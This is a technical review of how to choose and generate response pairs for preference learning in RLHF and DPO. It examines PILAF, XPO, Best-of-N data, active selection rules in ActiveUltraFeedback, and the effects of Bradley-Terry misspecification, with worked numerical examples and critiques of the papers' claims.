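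A third problem arises if people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) drops that assumption and models what happens when the learned policy generates the next round of data. Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. If the policy rarely produces C, almost all comparisons are between A and B, and the fitted reward for A is about 0.85 higher than for B. Training then makes the policy produce mostly A. Most comparisons now involve A, which loses to C, so the next policy favours C. The response the final policy favours therefore depends on when the developer stops.

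### PILAF's two tilted policies

Feng and colleagues keep the current policy as the source of responses but tilt it in two opposite directions. With r_θ = β log(π_θ/π_ref) as the implicit reward, the theoretical version of their method, T-PILAF, defines

π⁺(y | x) = π_θ(y | x) exp(r_θ(x, y)) / Z⁺(x),

π⁻(y | x) = π_θ(y | x) exp(−r_θ(x, y)) / Z⁻(x),

where Z⁺ and Z⁻ make the probabilities sum to one. Substituting for r_θ shows that π⁺ is proportional to π_θ^(1+β) · π_ref^(−β) and π⁻ to π_θ^(1−β) · π_ref^β. The first goes further in the direction in which training has already moved the policy, and the second goes part of the way back to the reference.

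For each prompt, the scheme works as follows:

1. With probability Z⁺Z⁻/(1 + Z⁺Z⁻), draw one response from π⁺ and the other from π⁻.
2. Otherwise, draw both from π_θ.
3. Multiply the pair's DPO loss by w(x) = (1 + Z⁺Z⁻)/Z̄, where Z̄ is the average of 1 + Z⁺Z⁻ over prompts.

Averaged over the order of the two responses, the probability of drawing the pair A, B is

π_θ(A | x) π_θ(B | x) / [2(1 + Z⁺Z⁻) σ'(r_θ(x, A) − r_θ(x, B))].

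Compared with ordinary sampling from the policy, T-PILAF therefore produces a pair more often when the predicted label variance σ' is small. An estimated gap of 3 multiplies a pair's frequency by a factor 5.5 times as large as a gap of 0 does. Uncertainty sampling does the opposite. Labels on pairs with a large gap are nearly predictable, so producing these pairs more often makes sense only in terms of the objective J.

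### Aligning the two gradients

Let Δr⋆ be the true reward gap of a pair, Δr_θ the implicit one, and g the difference between the gradients of the two implicit rewards. When A and B come from π_θ, the gradient of the policy's value is

∇J = (1/2β) E[(Δr⋆ − Δr_θ) g],

while the gradient of the DPO loss L, with no weights on the prompts, is

∇L = −E[(σ(Δr⋆) − σ(Δr_θ)) g].

The gradient ∇J uses errors in reward gaps, whereas the DPO gradient uses errors in choice probabilities. For example, one pair might have an implicit gap of 0 and a true gap of 0.5, and another an implicit gap of 3 and a true gap of 3.5. Both implicit gaps are too small by 0.5, so the errors count equally towards ∇J. In the DPO gradient they count as 0.122 and 0.018, so the first error gets almost seven times as much weight as the second.

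T-PILAF's sampling divides each probability error by σ'(Δr_θ), which turns the two values into 0.49 and 0.40, close to the correct 0.5. In general, (σ(Δr⋆) − σ(Δr_θ))/σ'(Δr_θ) equals Δr⋆ − Δr_θ to first order, so the loss on T-PILAF's pairs satisfies

∇L = −(β/Z̄) ∇J + T₂.

Apart from the remainder T₂, a small step that reduces the DPO loss then also increases J. The size of T₂ is at most 0.1(1 + e^(2R)) G/Z̄ times the mean squared error in the reward gaps, where R bounds the size of the rewards and G bounds the size of their gradients. T₂ vanishes quickly as the estimate improves, but the factor 0.1(1 + e^(2R)) grows from 0.84 at R = 1 to about 2,200 at R = 5, so the theorem guarantees little when the rewards are large and the early estimate is poor.

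The theorem also applies only to the policy that generated the pairs. If training continues on the same batch, the policy changes and the correction becomes out of date.

### Matching precision to the curvature of the objective

The second result applies the general covariance formula that Feng and colleagues prove for any sampling distribution. T-PILAF's factor of 1/σ' cancels the label variance in that formula, so the large-sample covariance of √n(θ̂ − θ⋆) is at most a constant times Σ⋆⁻¹, where Σ⋆ is now

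Σ⋆ = E_x[Cov_(y∼π⋆)(∇_θ r⋆(x, y))].

The same matrix gives the curvature of the objective at its maximum:

∇²J(π⋆) = −Σ⋆/β.

The estimate is therefore most precise in the directions where an error in θ would reduce J the most.

It follows that if Σ⋆ is invertible and there are d parameters, then in the limit of many labels the loss of value J(π⋆) − J(π̂) exceeds C·d(1 + ε)/n with probability at most exp(−(d/2)(ε − log(1 + ε))). The true reward doesn't appear explicitly in this bound, but C isn't a universal constant. In the detailed proof, C grows like 1/β, depends on Z⁺Z⁻, and includes a factor for how far the predicted label variance can exceed the true variance on any pair. That factor is large if the model predicts roughly even odds for a nearly certain outcome.

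The proof also has a weak point. It calculates the covariance of the gradients under the current policy, then replaces that policy with π⋆ in the last line without stating a condition for doing so. The result most safely describes sampling when the current policy is already close to the best one.

### The simplified algorithm

Calculating Z⁺ and Z⁻ would require a sum over every possible response. The practical algorithm, PILAF, sets both to 1. It therefore uses the tilted pair with probability 1/2 and drops the weights. It also tilts the policy one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If h_θ and h_ref are the two models' logits, the scores they turn into next-token probabilities, then

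π⁺(next token) = softmax((1 + β)h_θ − βh_ref),

π⁻(next token) = softmax((1 − β)h_θ + βh_ref).

This assumes the implicit reward formula holds for every unfinished response, not just complete ones. Each token's probability changes only slightly. For example, with β = 0.1 and only two possible tokens, a token with probability 0.80 under the current policy and 0.40 under the reference policy has probability 0.83 under π⁺ and 0.77 under π⁻. Over hundreds of tokens, such changes can add up to noticeably different responses.

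Neither theorem covers this version. Feng and colleagues justify setting Z⁺ and Z⁻ to 1 by saying implicit rewards are close to zero when β is small. The mixing probability depends on how much the implicit reward varies between responses to the same prompt, since a constant added to every reward cancels in Z⁺Z⁻. If the implicit rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, Z⁺Z⁻ would be about 2.7, and the exact rule would use the tilted pair 73% of the time instead of 50%.

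PILAF needs no extra labels, but each token of a tilted response requires a pass through both models, so generating a pair takes 1.5 times as much compute on average. The method also extends to RLHF with a separate reward model, but the theory then also assumes that training finds the exact best policy for each reward estimate.

### Experiments with Llama-3.1-8B

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on the preferred responses in Anthropic's HH data and used the result as the reference policy. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B simulated the labeller. During training it supplied only the winner of each pair, and afterwards it scored the trained policies' responses to about 8,550 test prompts. The KL penalty β was 0.1 throughout.

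In the iterative setting, the current policy answers all 161,000 training prompts before each round of training. At the start of the first round, π_θ equals π_ref, so both tilts disappear and PILAF is identical to ordinary sampling. The comparison therefore covers the second round, with every method starting from the same model. In the online setting, the policy generates new pairs at every training step. A third experiment repeated the online setting from a policy that had overfitted to a fixed dataset.

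| Sampling method | Iterative: reward / KL / J | Online: reward / KL / J | Online, overfitted start: reward / KL / J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from current policy | −10.16 / 35.20 / −13.68 | −4.96 / 21.50 / −7.11 | −3.95 / 39.85 / −7.93 |
| Highest and lowest of eight by implicit reward | −10.13 / 32.38 / −13.37 | −5.54 / 12.35 / −6.77 | −4.49 / 27.90 / −7.28 |
| Current against reference, with XPO's loss | −10.51 / 22.86 / −12.80 | −6.42 / 16.46 / −8.96 | −6.00 / 18.20 / −7.82 |
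| PILAF | −9.80 / 25.01 / −12.30 | −4.88 / 15.42 / −6.42 | −3.54 / 26.45 / −6.19 |

PILAF had the highest reward and the highest J in all three settings, though never the lowest KL divergence. In the online setting, its reward was almost the same as that of ordinary sampling, and the gain came from staying closer to the reference policy. (One entry looks like an error. The online reward and KL figures for XPO's loss imply a J of −8.07, not −8.96, but it comes last either way.)

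PILAF's gain in J over ordinary sampling was 1.38 in the iterative setting and 0.69 in the online one. Based on the gradient theorem, we would expect a larger gain online, because online training always uses fresh pairs, while the iterative version takes more than a thousand steps on pairs from an earlier policy. Gradient alignment may therefore not be the main reason PILAF works. Greater variety within pairs is another possible explanation, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two.

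Feng and colleagues report that PILAF needed over 40% less annotation and computing in the iterative setting, because it reached the other methods' final reward in about 40% fewer training steps. But the simulated labeller had labelled the whole batch before training began, and training passed over the batch twice, so the model had seen every label by the 60% mark. A run on a smaller batch would be needed to show that 40% fewer labels are enough. The computing saving also has to be weighed against the extra computing PILAF needs to generate responses. The tables give no error bars, and the same model served as labeller and judge.

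### Exploration by optimism

PILAF generates responses close to those the current policy already produces, so it helps little when the best response is very rare. The standard remedy in reinforcement learning is optimism, which means treating uncertain options as if they were as good as the data allow. Either the option turns out to be good, or trying it provides information that corrects the estimate.

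Xie and colleagues build optimism into DPO with a method called XPO. In each round, one response comes from the current policy and the other, ỹ, from the reference policy. After labelling, the method chooses the policy π that minimises

DPO loss + α Σ log π(ỹ),

where the sum runs over all the reference responses so far and α sets the strength of the bonus. The added term lowers the probability of the reference policy's usual responses and so moves probability to less familiar ones. If the unfamiliar responses lose their comparisons, the DPO loss moves it back.

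This counts as optimism because lowering log π(ỹ) raises the policy's implicit value estimate. That follows from an identity for the best policy, in which the reward of any response minus β log(π⋆/π_ref) equals the best attainable value for that prompt.

After T rounds, the best policy found by XPO is within about

(V + R) e^(2R) √(C_cov log|Π| / T)

of the optimum, ignoring other logarithmic factors. Here R is the range of rewards, V limits the size of the implicit rewards, and |Π| is the number of policies under consideration. The coverability C_cov describes how well the best possible data distribution would cover all these policies. In the example with two responses it is at most 2, even though the reference policy itself has terrible coverage. XPO thus avoids the exponential dependence on 1/β but keeps one on R. Since the error shrinks like 1/√T, the number of rounds grows like e^(4R).

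In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and three rounds of labelling, XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, two chat benchmarks. The same procedure without the bonus scored 27.3 and 24.9. XPO was slightly behind on both after the first round. Xie and colleagues caution that win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between training runs with different random seeds, more than the differences between the final scores.

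The bonus may not always be necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves guarantees for an algorithm without one. The algorithm draws one response from the best policy for the current reward estimate and the other from the reference policy. The KL penalty probably helps, because it prevents the policy from reducing any response's probability to zero. If estimated rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, every response keeps at least 1/22,000 of its probability under the reference policy. That is eventually enough for exploration, but exploring this way can take a very long time.

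### Why optimistic methods can still take exponentially long

Li and Yan show that some methods do take exponentially long, because they collect labels on one reward gap when the uncertainty is about another. The exponential factors in earlier guarantees are therefore not just a result of loose proofs.

The first example concerns VPO, which samples both responses from the current policy and uses optimistic estimates of how far that policy can beat a fixed baseline. The three possible responses, a₀, a₁ and a₂, have rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the baseline mostly produces a₀. If the first pair doesn't include a₀, the data is consistent with the optimistic assumption that a₁ and a₂ are far better than a₀. VPO then produces a₁ and a₂ almost exclusively, and comparing them with each other gives no information about a₀. With probability at least 16%, the policy stays at least 0.5 below the best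 value of J for ½·exp(r_max/β) rounds, where r_max is the largest reward the method allows. For r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds.

Taking the second response from the baseline fixes this, and XPO does so with the reference policy as its baseline. The second example shows the problem when the reference policy is poor. Here the reference policy almost always produces a₀, which now has a reward of 0, while a₁ has a reward of r_max and a₂ has r_max − 2. Suppose r_max is 10. In 1,000 comparisons with a₀, a₁ loses 0.05 times on average and a₂ loses 0.34 times, too few to tell which is better. A direct comparison would favour a₁ 88% of the time. The proof guarantees only that the loss is at least 0.01 with a probability of at least 1/64, but a policy that splits its output evenly between a₁ and a₂ has a loss of about 0.9 when β is 0.1.

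Li and Yan therefore replace the fixed baseline with the latest policy. In round t:

1. Draw one response from the policy of round t − 1 and the other from the policy of round t, and label the pair.
2. Refit the reward to all the labels, with a bonus for rewards under which some new policy would greatly improve on the policy of round t.
3. Use the best policy for that reward in round t + 1.

In the second example, both policies soon generate mainly a₁ and a₂, which are then compared directly. The total loss over T rounds is of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)) times a polynomial in the number of responses, the range of rewards and log T. It is also multiplied by κ^β, where κ measures how strongly the reference policy favours responses that people like less. For κ = 1,000 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 2, whereas the example suggests that methods with a fixed reference opponent have a loss at least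 proportional to κ.

The new bound has a slower rate than earlier guarantees. Those have a total loss of order √T, so halving the average loss per round takes four times as many rounds. Under the new bound, it takes 4.3 times as many for β = 0.1 and eight times as many for β = 1. Li and Yan conjecture that some slowdown is unavoidable without the exponential factors. The theorem covers a single prompt with a finite list of responses that share no features. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible responses of ten tokens, so even a number of labels polynomial in that count would be impractical. The choice of opponent still carries over to language models.

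Chen and colleagues, whose method also keeps updating the opponent, prove a bound for any response whose reward is at most 1 unit higher than its opponent's. The gap in reward between that response and the best one is at most 20R times the gap between their win rates against that opponent. Converting errors in win rates into errors in rewards therefore introduces no exponential factor.

### PILAF and the failure of reference-weighted pairs

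In simulations by Han and colleagues, choosing responses in proportion to their probability under the reference policy did badly. PILAF also samples from a policy and did well, but in a different situation.

| | PILAF experiments | Reference-weighted simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Source of responses | Current policy and two tilted versions | Reference policy's probabilities |
| Stage | After a first round of training | Before any labels |
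| Available responses | Anything the model can write | A fixed list |
| Measure of success | J | J |
| Alternatives tested | Other ways of generating pairs | Uniform choice and optimised designs |

The reference policy in the simulations was sharply peaked. Suppose it gives two responses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and eight others 0.0125 each. Drawing two different responses in proportion to these probabilities puts 71% of the labels on the pair of most likely responses. Any given pair of the eight rare responses gets about 0.3 labels out of 1,000 on average. A rare response that wins its only comparison can then receive an extremely high estimated reward, and the trained policy may move towards it because of that one label. This would explain why larger budgets barely helped.

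PILAF would have done no better in that position, because before any training its tilts are zero, so it samples both responses from the reference policy. Its experiments show an advantage in later rounds over other ways of generating responses, but they don't include a design that chooses pairs from a large pool.

The theories also differ in their objectives, although both start from J. T-PILAF makes the information in each direction proportional to the curvature of J, while Han and colleagues minimise the expected loss directly. In the earlier example, where one direction mattered nine times as much as the other, matching the curvature would mean splitting the labels 90/10. The weighted error would be 9/0.9 + 1/0.1 = 20, the same as for an even split and worse than the 16 of the best split, 75/25. Matching the curvature therefore doesn't necessarily give the smallest loss for a given number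 of labels, although Feng and colleagues call their sampling optimal.

Developers can combine generation and selection. *AERO* (2026) samples 20 responses per prompt from the latest policy and uses disagreement within an ensemble of reward models to decide which pairs need an outside label. The ensemble labels the rest. Both kinds of label train the policy, but only the outside labels train the ensemble, so the ensemble can't reinforce its own mistakes.

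## How far apart in quality the compared responses should be

For a fixed feature difference z, a label is most informative when the two responses are equally good, because the label variance σ'(θ·z) is highest when the reward gap θ·z is zero. Yet many successful datasets pair a response with a clearly worse one. According to Melikidze and colleagues, UltraFeedback's recipe is to draw four responses and pair the best with one of the other three, and the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 paired answers from a large model with answers from a small one.

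### What the case for near-ties assumes

The argument holds z fixed, but a longer z usually widens the reward gap too. If a developer can choose pairs with z of any length along one direction, the information about the weight is proportional to t²σ'(t), where t is the reward gap. This quantity rises from 0.06 at a gap of 0.5 to 0.20 at 1, peaks at 0.44 at about 2.4, and falls to 0.17 at 5. The peak is at the same value as for annotator reliability times the gap. Near-ties are more informative only when large feature differences cancel out in the reward.

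The formula also evaluates the label variance at a single value of θ, as if the developer already knew the gap. Early on, a developer may not know which of two very different responses people prefer. A pair is very informative when the developer can't predict the label but the choice is obvious to the labeller. If the gap is equally likely to be 3 or −3, one label raises the chance of having the right order from 50% to 95%. If the gap is equally likely to be 0.3 or −0.3, one label raises that chance only to 57%.

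Finally, the formula assumes that labels are as noisy as the Bradley-Terry model implies. They can be less noisy when a judge model scores both responses and picks the higher-scoring one, since it may give the same answer every time, or noisier when a person overlooks a real difference and guesses.

### The reward that Best-of-N data teaches

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study datasets built in three steps:

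1. Draw N responses to a prompt from a base distribution, usually a language model.
2. Ask a person or a judge for the best one, which becomes the chosen response.
3. Reject either a random one of the others (Best-vs-Random) or the worst (Best-vs-Worst).

With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison. The theory assumes a labeller who never makes mistakes about the true reward r⋆.

They first analyse a cleaner version, in which the rejected response is a fresh, independent draw from the base distribution. Let F(y) be the probability that a random response is no better than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it is strictly worse. The best of N draws is y with probability

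P_best(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N,

because all N draws must be no better than y and at least one must be y itself. In a dataset with independent chosen and rejected responses, the odds that A is the chosen one in a pair of A and B are P_best(A)P_base(B) to P_best(B)P_base(A). These odds have exactly the Bradley-Terry form, with the reward

r_N(y) = log( P_best(y) / P_base(y) ) + a constant for each prompt.

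If no single response is very likely, r_N(y) is close to (N − 1) log F(y) plus a constant. When the rejected response is an independent worst-of-N draw, the reward is close to (N − 1) log(F(y)/(1 − F(y))). Both rewards rank the responses in the same order as r⋆.

The table gives the gap in the learned reward, which Pukdee and colleagues call the margin, for responses at different percentiles of the base distribution.

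| Percentiles compared | Random rejected, N = 2 | Random rejected, N = 16 | Worst rejected, N = 2 | Worst rejected, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99th and 90th | 0.10 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 36 |
| 90th and 50th | 0.59 | 8.8 | 2.2 | 33 |
| 10th and 1st | 2.3 | 35 | 2.4 | 36 |

These margins grow linearly with N, even though the responses and people's opinions of them stay the same. The true reward affects the margins only through the ranking. The learned rewards therefore have the same range whether the best response to a prompt is slightly better than the worst or vastly better. A large margin results from how the developer built the pairs, so it can't be substituted for the true gap in the information formula.

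The scale still affects training. When the base distribution is also the reference policy, the policy that maximises average r_N minus the KL penalty is the best-of-N distribution if β is 1. If β is 0.1 and N is 4, it is approximately the best-of-31 distribution. So raising N has much the same effect as weakening the KL penalty.

In the two practical versions, the chosen response always beats the rejected one, so no finite reward fits the data exactly. Training keeps widening the margins until they reach the reward model's limit. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, if rewards can't exceed a limit B, the mean squared difference between the margins learned from Best-vs-Random data and those of the independent version is at most a constant divided by N − 1. For Best-vs-Worst, the bound is a constant times ρ^N, where 1 − ρ is the probability of the best or the worst possible response, whichever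 is rarer. This bound shrinks very slowly for a language model. If the rarer response has a probability of one in a million, 16 draws reduce the bound by less than 0.002%.

### Wider margins but less variety

A wider margin between the rewards of two responses makes their order easier to learn, because it takes a larger estimation error to reverse it. In their earlier paper, Pukdee and colleagues replaced a synthetic reward with evenly spaced ranks, which widened the smallest margins without changing the order. This change improved accuracy substantially when there were few labels, but hardly at all when there were many.

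The drawback of a large N is less variety in the comparisons. Suppose a prompt has ten equally likely responses. The fifth-worst appears in 20% of comparisons when N is 2. When N is 16, it appears in about 11% of Best-vs-Random comparisons and only 0.03% of Best-vs-Worst comparisons. If we draw a graph with a line between each pair of compared responses, then as N grows, the Best-vs-Random graph approaches a star around the best response, and the Best-vs-Worst graph approaches a single line between the best and the worst.

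Pukdee and colleagues measure this loss by connectivity, a quantity from their earlier paper that is low when the compared pairs give little information about the differences that matter on the test pairs. For the version with an independent random rejected response, they prove that connectivity is at least a constant times p^N, where p is the probability of the least likely response. The upper bound is a constant times the average over prompts of q^N + q, where q is the probability of a response below some chosen quality. As N grows, q^N shrinks exponentially but q stays the same, so the theorem allows an exponential decline in connectivity but doesn't prove one. The decline may well level off, because a star keeps every response connected to the best one.

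The two effects come together in a bound on ranking accuracy. With high probability, and for any k > 0,

accuracy ≥ Pr( |log(F(y)/F(y′))| ≥ k + M/N ) − D·C(n) / (N²k²λ).

Here y and y′ are the two responses in a test pair, λ is the connectivity, M and D are constants, and C(n) falls as the number of labels n rises. The first term is the share of test pairs with a target margin of at least Nk. The second is an upper limit on the share whose estimation error exceeds Nk. A larger N therefore improves the bound through N² but worsens it through λ.

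But C(n) includes a factor of 1/σ'(2B), which grows with N because B has to grow for the reward model to represent the target. For responses at the 90th and 10th percentiles, 1/σ' at the target margin rises from 11 when N is 2 to about 2 × 10¹⁴ when N is 16, while N² grows only 64-fold. The bound therefore can't show that a larger N helps, and the evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

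### Experiments with different values of N

The synthetic test used 16 items and a two-layer network, with independent rejected responses. Larger values of N gave higher accuracy with few labels. With 8,192 or more labels, N = 2 did as well or better, and at 131,072 labels it was up to 10% more accurate than N = 8.

Pukdee and colleagues ran a more realistic test with responses that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated to UltraFeedback prompts. As in their earlier test on real datasets, they fitted a linear reward to fixed features and treated another reward model's preferences as correct. Training on 2,048 labels with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 labels with N = 2, but required 32,768 generated responses instead of 16,384. Best-vs-Worst did better than Best-vs-Random with few labels and about equally well with many. Connectivity fell as N rose, but N = 2 never became more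 accurate than the larger values, perhaps because the test pairs depended less on the rarely compared responses.

They conclude that developers should use a large N when labels are scarce, but that depends on how much work each label takes. A tournament needs N − 1 pairwise comparisons to find the best of N, not at most log₂N as they state, which is the number of rounds. Finding the best of 16 this way for 2,048 prompts would take 30,720 comparisons, far more than the 8,192 it replaces. The large N saves work only if picking the best of 16 takes less than four times as much work as comparing two. That is plausible for images, which people can judge quickly, but much less so for long answers.

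Changing the base distribution can also widen margins. The margin between two responses grows faster when more of the base distribution lies between them, so Pukdee and colleagues recommend generating many responses of intermediate quality. However, the amount of probability between two responses is only a rough guide to their margin. In the table, the 99th and 90th percentiles have as much probability between them as the 10th and 1st, but their margin is 24 times smaller when the rejected responses are random. Best-vs-Random data therefore mostly trains a reward model to recognise bad responses, whereas improving a policy that is already good requires telling good responses apart.

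They tested the recommendation with 512 labels per dataset and N = 4. On PKU-SafeRLHF, generating more low-scoring responses improved accuracy, but generating more high-scoring ones substantially reduced it. Generating more high-scoring responses also reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where each test pair contained a correct solution and a convincing wrong one.

A rejected response can also be too bad or too good. In the earlier synthetic experiments by Pukdee and colleagues, connectivity was low when the rejected responses were strongly skewed towards either low or high scores.

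### Selecting pairs by their predicted gap

ActiveUltraFeedback, the pipeline of Melikidze and colleagues, directly tests comparisons between responses that differ widely in quality. It estimates uncertainty with an ensemble of small reward networks on a frozen language model, which gives a range of plausible rewards for each of the 30 candidate responses. Qwen 3 235B then scores the two selected responses from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average is labeled as preferred.

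Two of the rules favor pairs with large gaps. DRTS draws a random plausible reward for every response and selects the response with the highest, then draws again and selects the one with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap that the ranges allow, in effect adding the uncertainty to the estimated gap. Zhao and Jun's greedy method instead subtracts the estimated gap from the uncertainty, so among equally uncertain pairs it favors those with small estimated gaps.

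Three other rules come from research on dueling bandits, in which a learner repeatedly compares two options. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws a plausible reward for each response, selects the response with the highest, and then repeats the process to select the second. MaxMinLCB selects the response with the best worst-case chance of winning and pairs it with the opponent it is least certain to beat. InfoMax picks the pair whose choice probability is most uncertain. The comparison also includes MaxMin, which has the judge score all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst, and DeltaQwen, which always labels Qwen 3 32B's response as preferred to Qwen 3 0.6B's.

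Melikidze and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on each dataset, once as a reward model and once with DPO. The table shows the judge's average scores for the chosen and rejected responses, and the improvement over the starting model. The DPO column averages four benchmarks, and the last column gives the RewardBench 2 result.

| Rule | Chosen | Rejected | DPO gain | Reward model gain |
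|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback's recipe | 4.75 | 3.81 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

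For DPO, every rule that produced wide quality gaps did far better than random selection. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average DPO gains were 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, still more than twice the gain from random pairs. Much of the advantage came from the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, but both rules also did clearly better than random selection on TruthfulQA.

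The evidence for reward models is much weaker. Over the same five seeds, the average gains on RewardBench 2 were 0.277 for DRTS and 0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as for random pairs (0.278). The higher figures in the table seem to come from favourable runs.

DTS and MaxMinLCB did worse than random on both measures because they are designed to find the best response. They therefore compared two excellent responses, whose average scores differed by less than 0.3 on a five-point scale. As a result, the reward model was trained on few bad responses, and DPO trained the model to make one good response less likely than another. The quality of the chosen responses can't explain the difference, since those from DTS were slightly better than those from DRTS.

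InfoMax failed instead because it kept pairing mediocre answers. These came from small, older models, which behaved so erratically that the ensemble was most uncertain about their responses. DPO gained little from this data, but the reward model did at least as well as with random pairs. Pairs of similar quality therefore didn't harm reward modelling in themselves, and the narrow range of quality may have been the main problem with DTS and MaxMinLCB.

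DeltaQwen had the best DPO result but by far the worst reward model, probably because a reward model trained on responses from one fixed pair of models learns to recognise their styles. DeltaQwen also lost much of its advantage under IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, while DRTS and DeltaUCB stayed among the best rules. The variety of models in the pool also mattered. Restricting DRTS to the 15 largest models made DPO results substantially worse, but using only the five largest and five smallest worked nearly as well as using all 30.

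The experiment shows that uncertainty and quality are poor guides to DPO data when a judge supplies the labels. It doesn't refute the information formula, because none of the rules was a D-optimal design. When a judge scores two responses almost equally, its choice between them may be mostly noise, but the dataset records it as a full win. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) notes that Bradley-Terry training gives preferences of 0.51 and 0.99 the same label, and suggests asking AI judges for a confidence score and training on that instead.

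### If people do not choose as Bradley-Terry predicts

Let p(z) be the true probability that people choose the first response in a pair, and π(z) the share of labels on that pair. With unlimited data, the fit converges to the value θ† that solves

Σ π(z) (p(z) − σ(θ†·z)) z = 0.

If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, every bracketed term is zero at θ⋆, so π has no effect on the answer. Otherwise the errors only have to cancel on average, so changing π changes θ†.

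Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Then A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B always beats C. If a developer compares all three pairs equally often, the learned reward is 0.31 higher for B than for A. It is instead 0.35 higher for A than for B if 90% of the comparisons are between A and B and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs.

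The first result is an instance of a general rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when choices depend on something the reward model can't observe, such as who the labeller is, the fitted model ranks responses by Borda count, their average win rate against the alternatives. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) derives the same rule when opponents are drawn from a given distribution. In both results, each response has its own reward. B wins under this rule because it always beats C. Adding weak responses to a dataset can therefore determine which strong response ranks first.

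Some violations do less damage. In the simulations in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026), noise that didn't follow the distribution Bradley-Terry assumes biased the fit overall, but the estimated weights on shared features stayed unbiased. Pukdee and colleagues altered synthetic choice probabilities without changing the closest Bradley-Terry reward. With 131,072 labels, the fit recovered that reward about as well as it had before the change, but the average error in its predicted probabilities rose from 0.028 to 0.066.

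The covariance formula changes as well. The curvature of the log-likelihood is still

H = Σᵢ σ'(θ†·zᵢ) zᵢ zᵢᵀ,

but the noise in the gradient is now

V = Σᵢ (yᵢ − σ(θ†·zᵢ))² zᵢ zᵢᵀ,

where yᵢ is the label, 1 or 0 as before. The same expansion that gave I⁻¹ now gives

covariance of θ̂ ≈ H⁻¹ V H⁻¹.

Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance. On average, the squared term in V is p(1 − p) + (p − σ)², which is the actual label variance plus the model's squared error. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, V is approximately H and the formula reduces to H⁻¹.

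The formula assumes independent labels. If each labeller supplies many labels, the developer should sum each person's terms (yᵢ − σ(θ†·zᵢ)) zᵢ before forming V. With 50 labels per person on the same kind of pair and a correlation of 0.05 between a person's labels, the standard error is 1.9 times what the formula gives under independence. The sandwich covariance corrects the uncertainty around θ† but doesn't bring θ† closer to the reward the developer wanted.

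### When near-ties are unreliable

If people overlook the difference between two similar responses half the time, and guess when they do, a label on a near-tie is worth 0.0625 instead of 0.25 for the same z. That is less than the 0.105 for a reliable label on a pair with a gap of 2, but more than the 0.045 for a reliable label on a pair with a gap of 3.

The guesses also bias the fit. Suppose a single feature has a true weight of 1, and people guess half the time on pairs with z = 0.5 but never on pairs with z = 2.

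| Share of labels on the close pairs | Weight the fit converges to |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.94 |
| 0% | 1.00 |

With 1,000 labels, all on close pairs, the standard error is 0.13, and the sandwich formula gives the same figure. The estimate is four standard errors from the true value, and an active rule that favours close pairs would keep making this problem worse.

Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, build unreliable comparisons into the choice model. They argue that people have trouble with nearly identical items and also with very different ones, which lack a common ground for comparison. In their model, a person has an ideal point w in the feature space and prefers whichever item is closer to it. The noise in each perceived squared distance is proportional to that distance, so the probability of choosing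 item a over item b is

σ( (‖w − b‖² − ‖w − a‖²) / (s √(‖w − b‖⁴ + ‖w − a‖⁴)) ),

where s sets the amount of noise. Suppose there is one feature, s is 0.5, and the true ideal point is 1 unit from the current estimate. The developer places the two items at equal distances on either side of the estimate. At a distance of 0.1, the person picks the item on the correct side 63% of the time. At a distance of 1 the figure is 88%, and at 10 it is back to 63%.

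Their method, Info-Synth, constructs the pair that should reveal most about w. The expected information is the uncertainty about the answer before asking, minus the uncertainty that would remain if w were known. It approximately maximises this in three steps:

1. Centre the pair on the current estimate of w, so that either answer is equally likely.
2. Separate the items along the direction in which the estimate is most uncertain.
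3. Search for the distance at which the answer would be most reliable.

The first step requires a pair that is nearly tied under the current estimate, and the third requires a pair that the person can easily tell apart. A pair can meet both conditions as long as the estimate is uncertain. In this model, the best distance between the items is proportional to that uncertainty, so later pairs should be closer together as labels accumulate and reduce it.

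Nadagouda and colleagues present no data for their claim about human reliability. Their formula also has no lower limit on the differences people can notice. If two items and the ideal point all move closer together in proportion, the predicted reliability stays the same, which can't be right for two paraphrases of one answer. The method constructs points in feature space rather than texts, so for language models it has to use existing pairs. Matching each constructed item to its nearest neighbour can change the direction and length of the difference between the two items, so Nadagouda and colleagues search for pairs that lose as little information as possible.

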